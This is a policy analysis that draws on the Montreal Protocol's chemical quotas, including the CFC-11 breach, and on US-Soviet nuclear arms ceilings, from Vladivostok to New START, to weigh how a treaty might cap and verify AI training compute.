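The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) takes 1986 as the baseline year for the main CFCs. Because that year had already ended when governments signed, nobody could raise production to get a larger quota. As a concession, a state with plants under construction or under contract before the signing could add their output to its baseline if it had provided for them in national law before 1987 and completed them by the end of 1990. States building large data centres would probably ask for something similar.

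The treaty froze CFCs at the baseline in 1989 and later cut them to zero in steps. Other schedules cover the chemicals that replaced them. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do much less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do almost none but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty weights HFCs by their warming effect instead of their ozone damage. The table gives the main steps for consumption as percentages of each group's own baseline.

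| Chemicals | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | 100 from 1989, 25 from 1994, zero from 1996 | Zero from 2010 |
| HCFCs | 100 from 1996, 65 from 2004, 25 from 2010, 10 from 2015, zero from 2020 | 100 from 2013, 90 from 2015, 65 from 2020, 32.5 from 2025, zero from 2030 |
| HFCs | 90 from 2019, 60 from 2024, 30 from 2029, 20 from 2034, 15 from 2036 | 100 from 2024, 90 from 2029, 70 from 2035, 50 from 2040, 20 from 2045 |

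Some countries have a slightly different HFC schedule, and both HCFC phase-outs leave a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

UNEP's *Article 5* allowed a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kg of CFCs and halons per person to delay its cuts by ten years. Its baseline was its average consumption for 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kg per person if that was lower. Those years were still in the future in 1987, so a country could raise its baseline by using more CFCs first, limited only by the per-person cap. The parties made a similar choice in 2016, when they agreed that most developing countries' HFC baselines would depend on their use in 2020 to 2022.

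Developed countries also pay into a fund that covers the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries. The treaty states that these countries' ability to comply depends on this money and on access to new technology.

New knowledge can show that a schedule is too lenient, so expert panels review the limits at least every four years. The parties can then tighten a limit or change a chemical's weight without negotiating a new treaty, though adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment. If they cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developing countries and most of the other countries present. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after notification. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, for example, lowered one part of the formula for HCFC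 baselines from 3.1 to 2.8 percent. No single state can block an adjustment, whereas in MIRI's draft treaty either of the council's two initial members could hold up a change to the FLOP limits.

### Moving quotas between states and firms

A state may transfer part of its production limit to another state for one or more years if their combined production stays within their combined limits and both notify the secretariat. Suppose the invented state closes an old plant in 1994 and transfers 1,000 of its 3,500 weighted tonnes to a neighbour. It can then import another 1,000 tonnes from that neighbour and keep its consumption at 3,250 tonnes. Such transfers let production move to the most efficient factories without increasing the total.

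Consumption limits are much harder to transfer than production limits. The treaty allows transfers only for HCFCs, only between developed countries, and only if the country giving up part of its limit used little CFC per person in 1989. But members of a regional economic organisation may meet their consumption limits jointly, as European Union members do. Members that do this also don't have to report trade with each other, which would be hard to count in a single market.

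Each exported tonne of a controlled substance counts against both the producing state's production limit and the importing state's consumption limit. A compute treaty could copy this by giving every state one limit on operations performed within its borders and another on operations directed by companies based there. Every training run would then count against one limit of each kind, so a company couldn't escape both by training in a country with different rules.

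The Protocol leaves each government to divide its total among companies. The United States did this by past use, the method described earlier, giving firms allowances based on how much they had produced or imported in 1986 and letting them trade. A United Nations handbook for developing countries warns that investment in alternatives and recycling is likely to fail without a strong national policy, because companies still have an economic reason to make and use the old chemicals.

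The treaty also restricts trade with states that stay outside it. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to ban imports of listed products that contained CFCs, and to study whether they could ban products made with CFCs but not containing them. A compute treaty could similarly bar chip sales to outsiders and the use of models that outsiders had trained. It would be much harder to trace software written with the help of such a model.

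### Essential uses and feedstock

After a phase-out, the parties can still allow production for uses they agree are essential. They approve the amount collectively, so a state can't exempt itself. The treaty itself also contains some exemptions. Until 2030, developed countries may use up to 0.5 percent of their HCFC baseline each year for a short list of purposes, including servicing existing refrigerators and treating burns with medical sprays. Developing countries may use 2.5 percent for the same purposes from 2030 to 2040, averaged over the ten years.

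Feedstock has no such limit. When a factory uses a controlled chemical entirely as an ingredient for making another, the state subtracts the full amount from its production, on the reasoning that the chemical is used up and so never reaches the ozone layer. States also leave out the pesticide methyl bromide when it is used to treat goods for quarantine or before shipping.

External inference would have roughly the same place in a compute budget as feedstock has in the Protocol. Both are large commercial uses that people exempt because they assume nothing harmful escapes. That assumption is wrong for feedstock if some of the chemical leaks from the factory, and for inference if answers to customers end up as training data.

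### Yearly reports and the CFC-11 case

Within nine months of the end of each year, states report to the secretariat how much of each chemical they produced, imported, exported, destroyed and used as feedstock. Since 2000 they have also had to license imports and exports, including those of recycled material. If a state misses its targets, a committee of ten parties looks into the case and usually starts by offering advice and help. The full meeting of the parties can issue a caution or suspend the state's rights under the treaty.

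A similar reporting deadline would be far too late for compute. A run in January could go unreported until September of the following year, and the example developer could use up a year's budget in two months.

The Protocol has an independent check that most treaties lack, because CFCs mix into the air and scientists can measure them without permission from the state that released them. Scientists discovered the largest known breach this way. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling only half as fast as it had before 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, even though reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

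The researchers considered two explanations other than unreported production. Simulations suggested that a change in how air circulates in the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent increase, but not all of it. Old foam and equipment could also have been releasing CFC-11 faster than before, but the share escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years, which the researchers considered improbable. They also found that the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, and that air rich in CFC-11 had begun to arrive in Hawaii together with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia. They concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

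A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park et al., 2019) traced much of the rise using frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise and came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The researchers couldn't locate the rest of the global rise because much of the world has too few stations.

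According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, evidence also emerged in 2018 that 18 Chinese companies were using CFC-11 in foam insulation. China's environment ministry disputed the findings from the air measurements but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties for illegal production. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* attributes China's crackdown to the studies and investigations.

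Global emissions then fell quickly, dropping by 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019 to reach 52,000 tonnes, according to *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* from NOAA, the US agency whose scientists found the rise. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, think the world has avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. But they also estimate that eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, probably in products made with the illegal supply. That is more than two years of global emissions at the 2019 rate, and it will escape over time even though the production has stopped.

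### Results and leaks

Even with this episode, the Protocol has worked well. Global CFC-11 emissions in 2019 were about 15 percent of their late-1980s peak, and the Antarctic ozone hole shows signs of recovery. The online encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* reports projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

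Recovery is delayed partly by chemicals still held in old products. In 2008, foam and equipment contained about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, which Montzka and colleagues' figures suggest was escaping at roughly 4 percent a year. The treaty limits new production, so it does little about chemicals already in buildings. The same may be happening with HCFC-141b, a replacement chemical. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* describes emissions from foam products at the end of their life. Inventories for China predicted that these would increase, but air measurements showed China's emissions falling, so estimates of leaks from old stock can be quite wrong.

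Smugglers exploited a different gap, the one between countries' phase-out dates. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for their own use in 1996, while developing countries could continue until 2010, so for 14 years smugglers could take CFCs made legally in developing countries and sell them in rich countries, where there was unmet demand. Recycled CFCs didn't count as production, which gave smugglers a reason to label new chemicals as used ones. Requiring licenses for trade in both new and recycled CFCs made this harder.

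Carbon tetrachloride, another controlled chemical that factories use as feedstock, shows how unreliable the records for an exemption can be. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports that estimates of China's 2014 emissions from inventories of known uses were about 5,000 and 7,000 tonnes, while estimates from atmospheric measurements were 18,000 and 26,000 tonnes. By 2021–2022, weighted emissions from eastern China were about as large as the earlier rise in CFC-11, and researchers still hadn't reconciled the inventories with the atmospheric measurements.

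Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23 as a by-product. The parties agreed to destroy it as far as practicable from 2020. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* finds that emissions from eastern China fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023, a smaller reduction than the parties had promised.

Some harmful chemicals aren't on the treaty's list. China's emissions of one of them, dichloromethane, rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. If global dichloromethane emissions stay at their 2019 level, they could delay Antarctic ozone recovery by about five years compared with no such emissions, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. A compute budget that covered only listed kinds of training would have the same weakness, since developers could switch to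 an unlisted kind.

### How far the model fits compute

Several parts of the Protocol would transfer fairly easily to a compute treaty. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer make advanced AI chips or train frontier models. The weighted tonne shows that a common unit needn't be perfect. The Protocol describes its weights as estimates, and where scientists give a range, states must use the highest value. A compute treaty could likewise require states to use the highest estimate when it's unclear how many operations a job took.

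Declining quotas can also be applied to compute. But while any cut in CFC production reduces the harm that new CFCs cause, a compute ceiling has to fall just to keep effective compute constant.

Substitutes are a more serious difference. Companies accepted the end of CFCs partly because they could sell something else that kept food cold. The treaty encouraged this by giving developed countries an HCFC allowance equal to their HCFC use in 1989 plus 2.8 percent of their CFC use that year, both in weighted tonnes. If the invented state's CFC consumption was still 13,000 weighted tonnes in 1989, and its HCFC consumption was 100, its allowance would be

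0.028 × 13,000 + 100 = 464 weighted tonnes.

HCFC-22 has a weight of only 0.055, so this allows more than 8,400 ordinary tonnes of it, about 60 percent of the mass of CFCs the state consumed in 1986. The state could keep most of its refrigerators running while doing a small fraction of the damage to the ozone layer that the CFCs did.

Training compute has no comparable substitute. The closest is a better algorithm, but that gives a developer the same capability for fewer FLOP, and the limit is meant to control capability. Customers could keep their existing models, but a company whose business depends on having the best model would have much less to gain from a compute treaty than a chemical company with a new refrigerant had from the Protocol.

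Computing also leaves no trace comparable to CFC emissions, which mix through the global atmosphere and can be detected at a station in Hawaii. A data centre's heat and power use give inspectors much less evidence. Throughout the years of cheating on CFC-11, official reports showed almost no production. If states had relied on those reports alone, they might never have noticed the cheating.

Even with atmospheric measurements, about five years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and its publication. That delay was tolerable because even 13,000 extra tonnes a year damage the ozone layer slowly, but a hidden AI project could train several generations of models in that time. The breach was also unusually easy to recognise because the permitted amount of new production for ordinary uses was zero. Under a compute budget, inspectors would have to detect an excess over a large permitted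 total.

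## Aggregate ceilings in arms treaties

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of a chemical a state may make in a year. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow instead limited how many long-range weapons each side could have at any one time. Most of them allowed "freedom to mix", which let each side choose its own combination of weapons within the total. A compute budget similarly lets a developer choose how to divide its total compute.

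### From Vladivostok to New START

In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met near Vladivostok and agreed on equal totals. Their public statement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), left out the numbers. Ford announced them soon afterwards, in remarks preserved by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. The U.S. Department of State's *Aide-Mémoire*, a secret record of the deal, left each side free to choose the composition, provided that it built no new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. (A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a missile.)

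Freedom to mix helped because the Soviet and American forces were very different. *SALT Fact Sheet* (Sonnenfeldt and Lodal, 1974) put the Soviet force at about 2,500 missiles and bombers and the American force at about 2,300. Soviet missiles could lift about twice as much in total, while the United States had more warheads, more bombers and better accuracy. The 1972 interim agreement had covered only missiles and set unequal limits, 1,710 for the United States and about 2,350 for the Soviet Union. Counting bombers too let both sides accept the same limit while keeping different forces.

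The ceiling was also high. According to Sonnenfeldt and Lodal, the Soviet Union would have to retire about 100 missiles or bombers, and the United States would have about 10 percent fewer multiple-warhead missiles than planned. A compute budget set close to what developers already intend to use would be easy to agree on for the same reason, and would change about as little.

The later treaties kept the basic design. All the figures below apply to each side separately.

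| Agreement | Totals | Limits within the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok, 1974 | 2,400 missiles and bombers | 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers, then 2,250 from 1981 | 1,320, 1,200 and 820 for certain types |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | 154 heavy missiles; three limits on warheads |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | None |
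| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers; 1,550 warheads | None |

The United States never ratified SALT II, but Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to comply if the Soviet Union did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

The Moscow Treaty, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (2002), shows how little an aggregate ceiling can require. The parties had until 31 December 2012 to meet the ceiling, which the treaty defined by reference to statements by the two presidents. New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, before the deadline.

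Article II of the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), known as New START, gives each party the right to determine the "composition and structure" of its forces. The treaty limits each party to 800 launchers and bombers, counting both those that are deployed, meaning ready for use with a missile loaded, and those that are not. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the parties added this third limit during the negotiations. The limit presumably reassured both sides, because a state with a stock of empty launchers could expand its force quickly after leaving the treaty.

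New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

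The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. One obstacle is the difference in arsenal size. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the other two at more than 5,000 each. China has long wanted the other two to make large cuts before it accepts limits. States with little compute could likewise want those with more to make large cuts before they accept a national ceiling.

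### Two forces that fit the same limits

New START counts every warhead on a deployed missile and counts each deployed bomber as one warhead. The table shows two invented forces that would both comply.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 with 1 warhead each | 100 with 10 warheads each |
| Submarine missiles | 220 with 5 warheads each | 100 with 4 warheads each |
| Bombers | 50 | 150 |
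| Deployed missiles and bombers (limit 700) | 670 | 350 |
| Counted warheads (limit 1,550) | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| Empty launchers and spare bombers | 100 | 50 |
| All launchers and bombers (limit 800) | 770 | 400 |

Force B has about half as many missiles and bombers as Force A but the same number of counted warheads. New START treats the two forces as equally acceptable, but Force B is more vulnerable to a surprise attack. An attacker that aims two warheads at each silo can destroy 1,000 of Force B's warheads with 200 of its own, but would need 800 to destroy 400 of Force A's. Force B's owner would therefore have more reason to fire first in a crisis, before it lost its land-based missiles.

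### What the counting rules distort

The bomber rule also obscures how many weapons each force can deliver. If each bomber in the example has room for 16 weapons, Force A could deliver 2,300 and Force B 3,800, although both count as 1,550. Defenders of the rule usually argue that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack because they are slow and their crews can be called back. Negotiators also found it hard to agree on a higher number per bomber, because bombers don't normally have nuclear weapons on board.

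START I was stricter. According to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, each US bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each Soviet one as eight. Beyond the first 150 American or 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, each counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped for. Other nuclear bombers counted as one warhead. If all the bombers in the example were American and carried cruise missiles, this rule would raise Force A's count to 2,000 warheads and Force B's to 2,900.

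The treaties also counted the warheads on missiles differently. START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that number even if it carried fewer. For a new type, the number was normally the most warheads its owner had released, or practised releasing, in a flight test. New START counts the warheads actually on each missile, which is more accurate but requires inspectors to look inside.

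SALT II had a similar rule for launchers, set out in the treaty's agreed statements, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. If a side had tested a launcher with an intercontinental missile, all its launchers of that type counted, apart from those used only for tests and training. The rule suited verification by satellite, because satellites can recognise a type of launcher but can't see what is in it.

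A regulator that couldn't inspect computing jobs could use the same method and treat every advanced chip as a training chip unless the owner had visibly modified it. START I required a similar modification before a side got credit for removing warheads. If a side took more than two warheads off certain missiles, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one, so that it couldn't easily put the warheads back.

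A lenient counting rule like the one for bombers would be more dangerous in a compute budget, because bombers take years to build, while a developer could move its chips to the leniently counted use the same day. Suppose the rules counted only a tenth of the operations that generate synthetic data, because drafters thought this work less worrying than training. A developer could then do ten times as much of it within the same budget, and would look for ways to turn training into data generation.

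### Limits within the total

Negotiators added sublimits for weapons that were more dangerous than others that counted equally toward the total. The main case was the multiple-warhead missile. Under a ceiling on launchers, a missile with ten warheads counts the same as a missile with one, so both sides had an incentive to replace single-warhead missiles with multiple-warhead ones.

SALT II set a total ceiling with lower ceilings inside it, as set out in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. From 1981, each side could have 2,250 launchers and bombers in total. At most 1,320 of these could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 of the 1,320 could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, and at most 820 of those could be land-based. A side that built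 820 on land could have 380 at sea and 120 cruise-missile bombers, with 930 places left for less capable weapons. If it built only 500 on land, it could have 700 at sea.

The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each missile. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than that type had already carried in tests. Each side could introduce one new type with up to ten warheads, and submarine missiles could carry up to 14. A side could still have had 16,800 warheads by putting 14 on each of 1,200 submarine missiles. START I later capped the total number of warheads.

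START I's limit on "heavy" missiles, which were very large land-based missiles, shows the problem with free mixing most clearly. The treaty allowed 154 of them with 1,540 warheads, so they could make up less than a tenth of a side's missiles and bombers but a quarter of its warheads. Without this separate limit, a side free to mix weapons might have built many more of them. The treaty also limited total throw-weight, the load that a side's missiles could lift, to 3,600 tonnes, so a side couldn't escape the limit by making each missile bigger. This worked a little like weighting chips by speed.

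Negotiators can also want a sublimit for political reasons rather than because of the danger it addresses. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Ford-Brezhnev talks records the US secretary of state telling the Soviet side that it would make no strategic difference whether it had 200 or 300 heavy missiles with multiple warheads. He wanted a limit mainly because it would help politically in the United States, where it would balance a limit on American B-1 bombers. Negotiators on compute could likewise choose a limit on large runs because the public understands it or because it offsets a concession elsewhere.

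A run limit inside a compute budget serves the same purpose as the limit on warheads per missile. SALT II also suggests a more detailed arrangement than the B/T calculation described earlier, with a separate cap on the total compute used for large runs. For the example developer, with a budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, the rules could allow at most half the budget for runs above 10^26 FLOP and forbid any run above 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer could then do three runs of the largest permitted size, instead of the six that the budget and run limit alone would allow, and still have more than half its budget for smaller work. As with any run limit, inspectors would have to establish which jobs were part of the same run.

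### Two treaties with a total and a limit on each item

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the total tonnage of each country's aircraft carriers and the size of each carrier. It allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons each, Japan 81,000, and France and Italy 60,000 each. No carrier could normally exceed 27,000 tons. The United States could therefore have five carriers of the largest normal size and Japan three, or more if they built smaller ones. Each country could also build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons if it stayed within its total. The United States used this exception to convert two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

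The same treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their total tonnage, and the navies went on to build many cruisers at or near that size. The United States, Britain and Japan added totals for cruisers in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A per-run threshold without a compute budget would likewise allow any number of training runs just below the threshold.

The 1922 treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it exceeded 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to be smaller. The 1930 treaty closed this loophole by counting smaller carriers too. If a compute budget counted only jobs above a minimum size, developers would have a similar incentive to design jobs below it.

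The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1976, limited both the yield of individual explosions and the aggregate yield of groups of explosions used for purposes such as digging canals and reservoirs. No single explosion could exceed 150 kilotons, and no group could exceed 1.5 megatons, ten times as much. Explosions formed a group if they followed one another within five seconds and each was no more than 40 kilometres from the next. A group could exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side could identify each explosion and measure its yield separately.

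The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty's limit on group explosions is closer to a rule against splitting than to a yearly budget. Explosions were grouped by time and distance, much as a compute regulator might group jobs by the data passing between them, but the treaty did not limit the number of groups in a year. The limit was never really tested in practice, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped carrying out such explosions by the time the treaty took effect in December 1990.

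### How each side checked the totals

SALT II relied on "national technical means", mainly satellites, for verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, and they kept an agreed list of how many weapons each had in every category. This was enough for a rough count of large objects, but satellites can't show how many warheads are inside a missile.

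New START combined several checks, each of which made the others more useful:

- The parties kept a shared database of missiles, launchers, bombers and the facilities that held them.
- Weapons had unique identifiers, so an inspector could match a particular missile to its entry.
- Each party notified the other when the data changed.
- Inspectors visited bases to confirm the declared weapons and count warheads, and visited other sites to check weapons in storage or confirm that a party had eliminated them.
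- Satellites watched for anything that the declarations left out.

Under the treaty, a missile also started to count when it first left the factory, a silo when workers installed and closed its door, and a submarine's launchers when the submarine first entered the water. From then on, the treaty allowed each weapon only in certain kinds of places. For example, deployed launchers for land-based missiles had to stay at missile bases, and a missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between facilities.

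These rules made cheating easier to recognise. If a satellite photographed a missile launcher in a forest far from any declared base, the other side could object without recounting the whole force. A chip agreement could likewise require all advanced chips to be in declared data centres. Inspectors who found a working cluster anywhere else would have proof of a violation, however few FLOP it had performed.

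The system had stopped working long before the treaty expired. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the numerical limits.

### Counting objects and adding up operations

A launcher limit applies to a stock, the number of objects that exist at one moment. If N(t) is the number of launchers on day t and L is the limit, the treaty requires

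N(t) ≤ L for every day t.

A compute budget limits a flow, the total operations performed over an accounting period, and those operations leave no object behind to count. An inspector who counts missile silos knows that day's total and has a good idea of the next day's, because nobody can build a silo overnight. An inspector who visits a data centre in December can observe that day's operations but none of those from March.

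The difference matters most when verification fails. After inspections under New START stopped, the missiles still existed and most of the launchers were visible by satellite. Inspectors could have recounted the force if they had been allowed back. If inspectors lost access to the example developer's records for six months, its fleet could perform 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, more than three times its yearly budget. When they returned, they would find the same chips in the same buildings, and the developer could have copied the weights of any new model elsewhere and deleted them from the site.

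The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty shows that states can agree to limit events, but seismometers can record a 150-kiloton explosion from far away, whereas training an AI model produces no such signal.

Capping chips suits states that don't trust each other better than capping operations, because chips persist, they can carry serial numbers, and inspectors can count them again after a gap in inspections. START I and New START both allowed modernisation, so a fixed number of missiles could become more accurate every year. A ceiling in H100-equivalents would avoid the same problem with faster chips, though not with better algorithms.

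Chips are still harder to count than missiles. New START covered at most 800 launchers and bombers on each side, while the example developer has a million chips. A truck can carry thousands of chips, and a hidden cluster needs no silo or submarine. Missiles also have few civilian uses, so a low limit on them does almost no economic harm. If a national ceiling of 10^28 FLOP a year had to be guaranteed by limiting hardware alone, a state running its chips at 40 percent utilisation could have only about 790,000 H100-equivalents. That is fewer than the example developer owns, and those chips would also have to serve the whole country's customers.

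A compromise could be modelled on New START's two limits on launchers. One ceiling would apply to all of a state's chips, and a lower one would apply to those in data centres capable of training. The remaining chips would be at the modified inference-only sites described earlier. The lower ceiling would restrict research while the state was in the agreement, and the higher one would restrict how far it could expand research after leaving. Inspectors would need records of individual jobs only to check how each developer had used its share, and a government could collect those records domestically without showing them to a rival.
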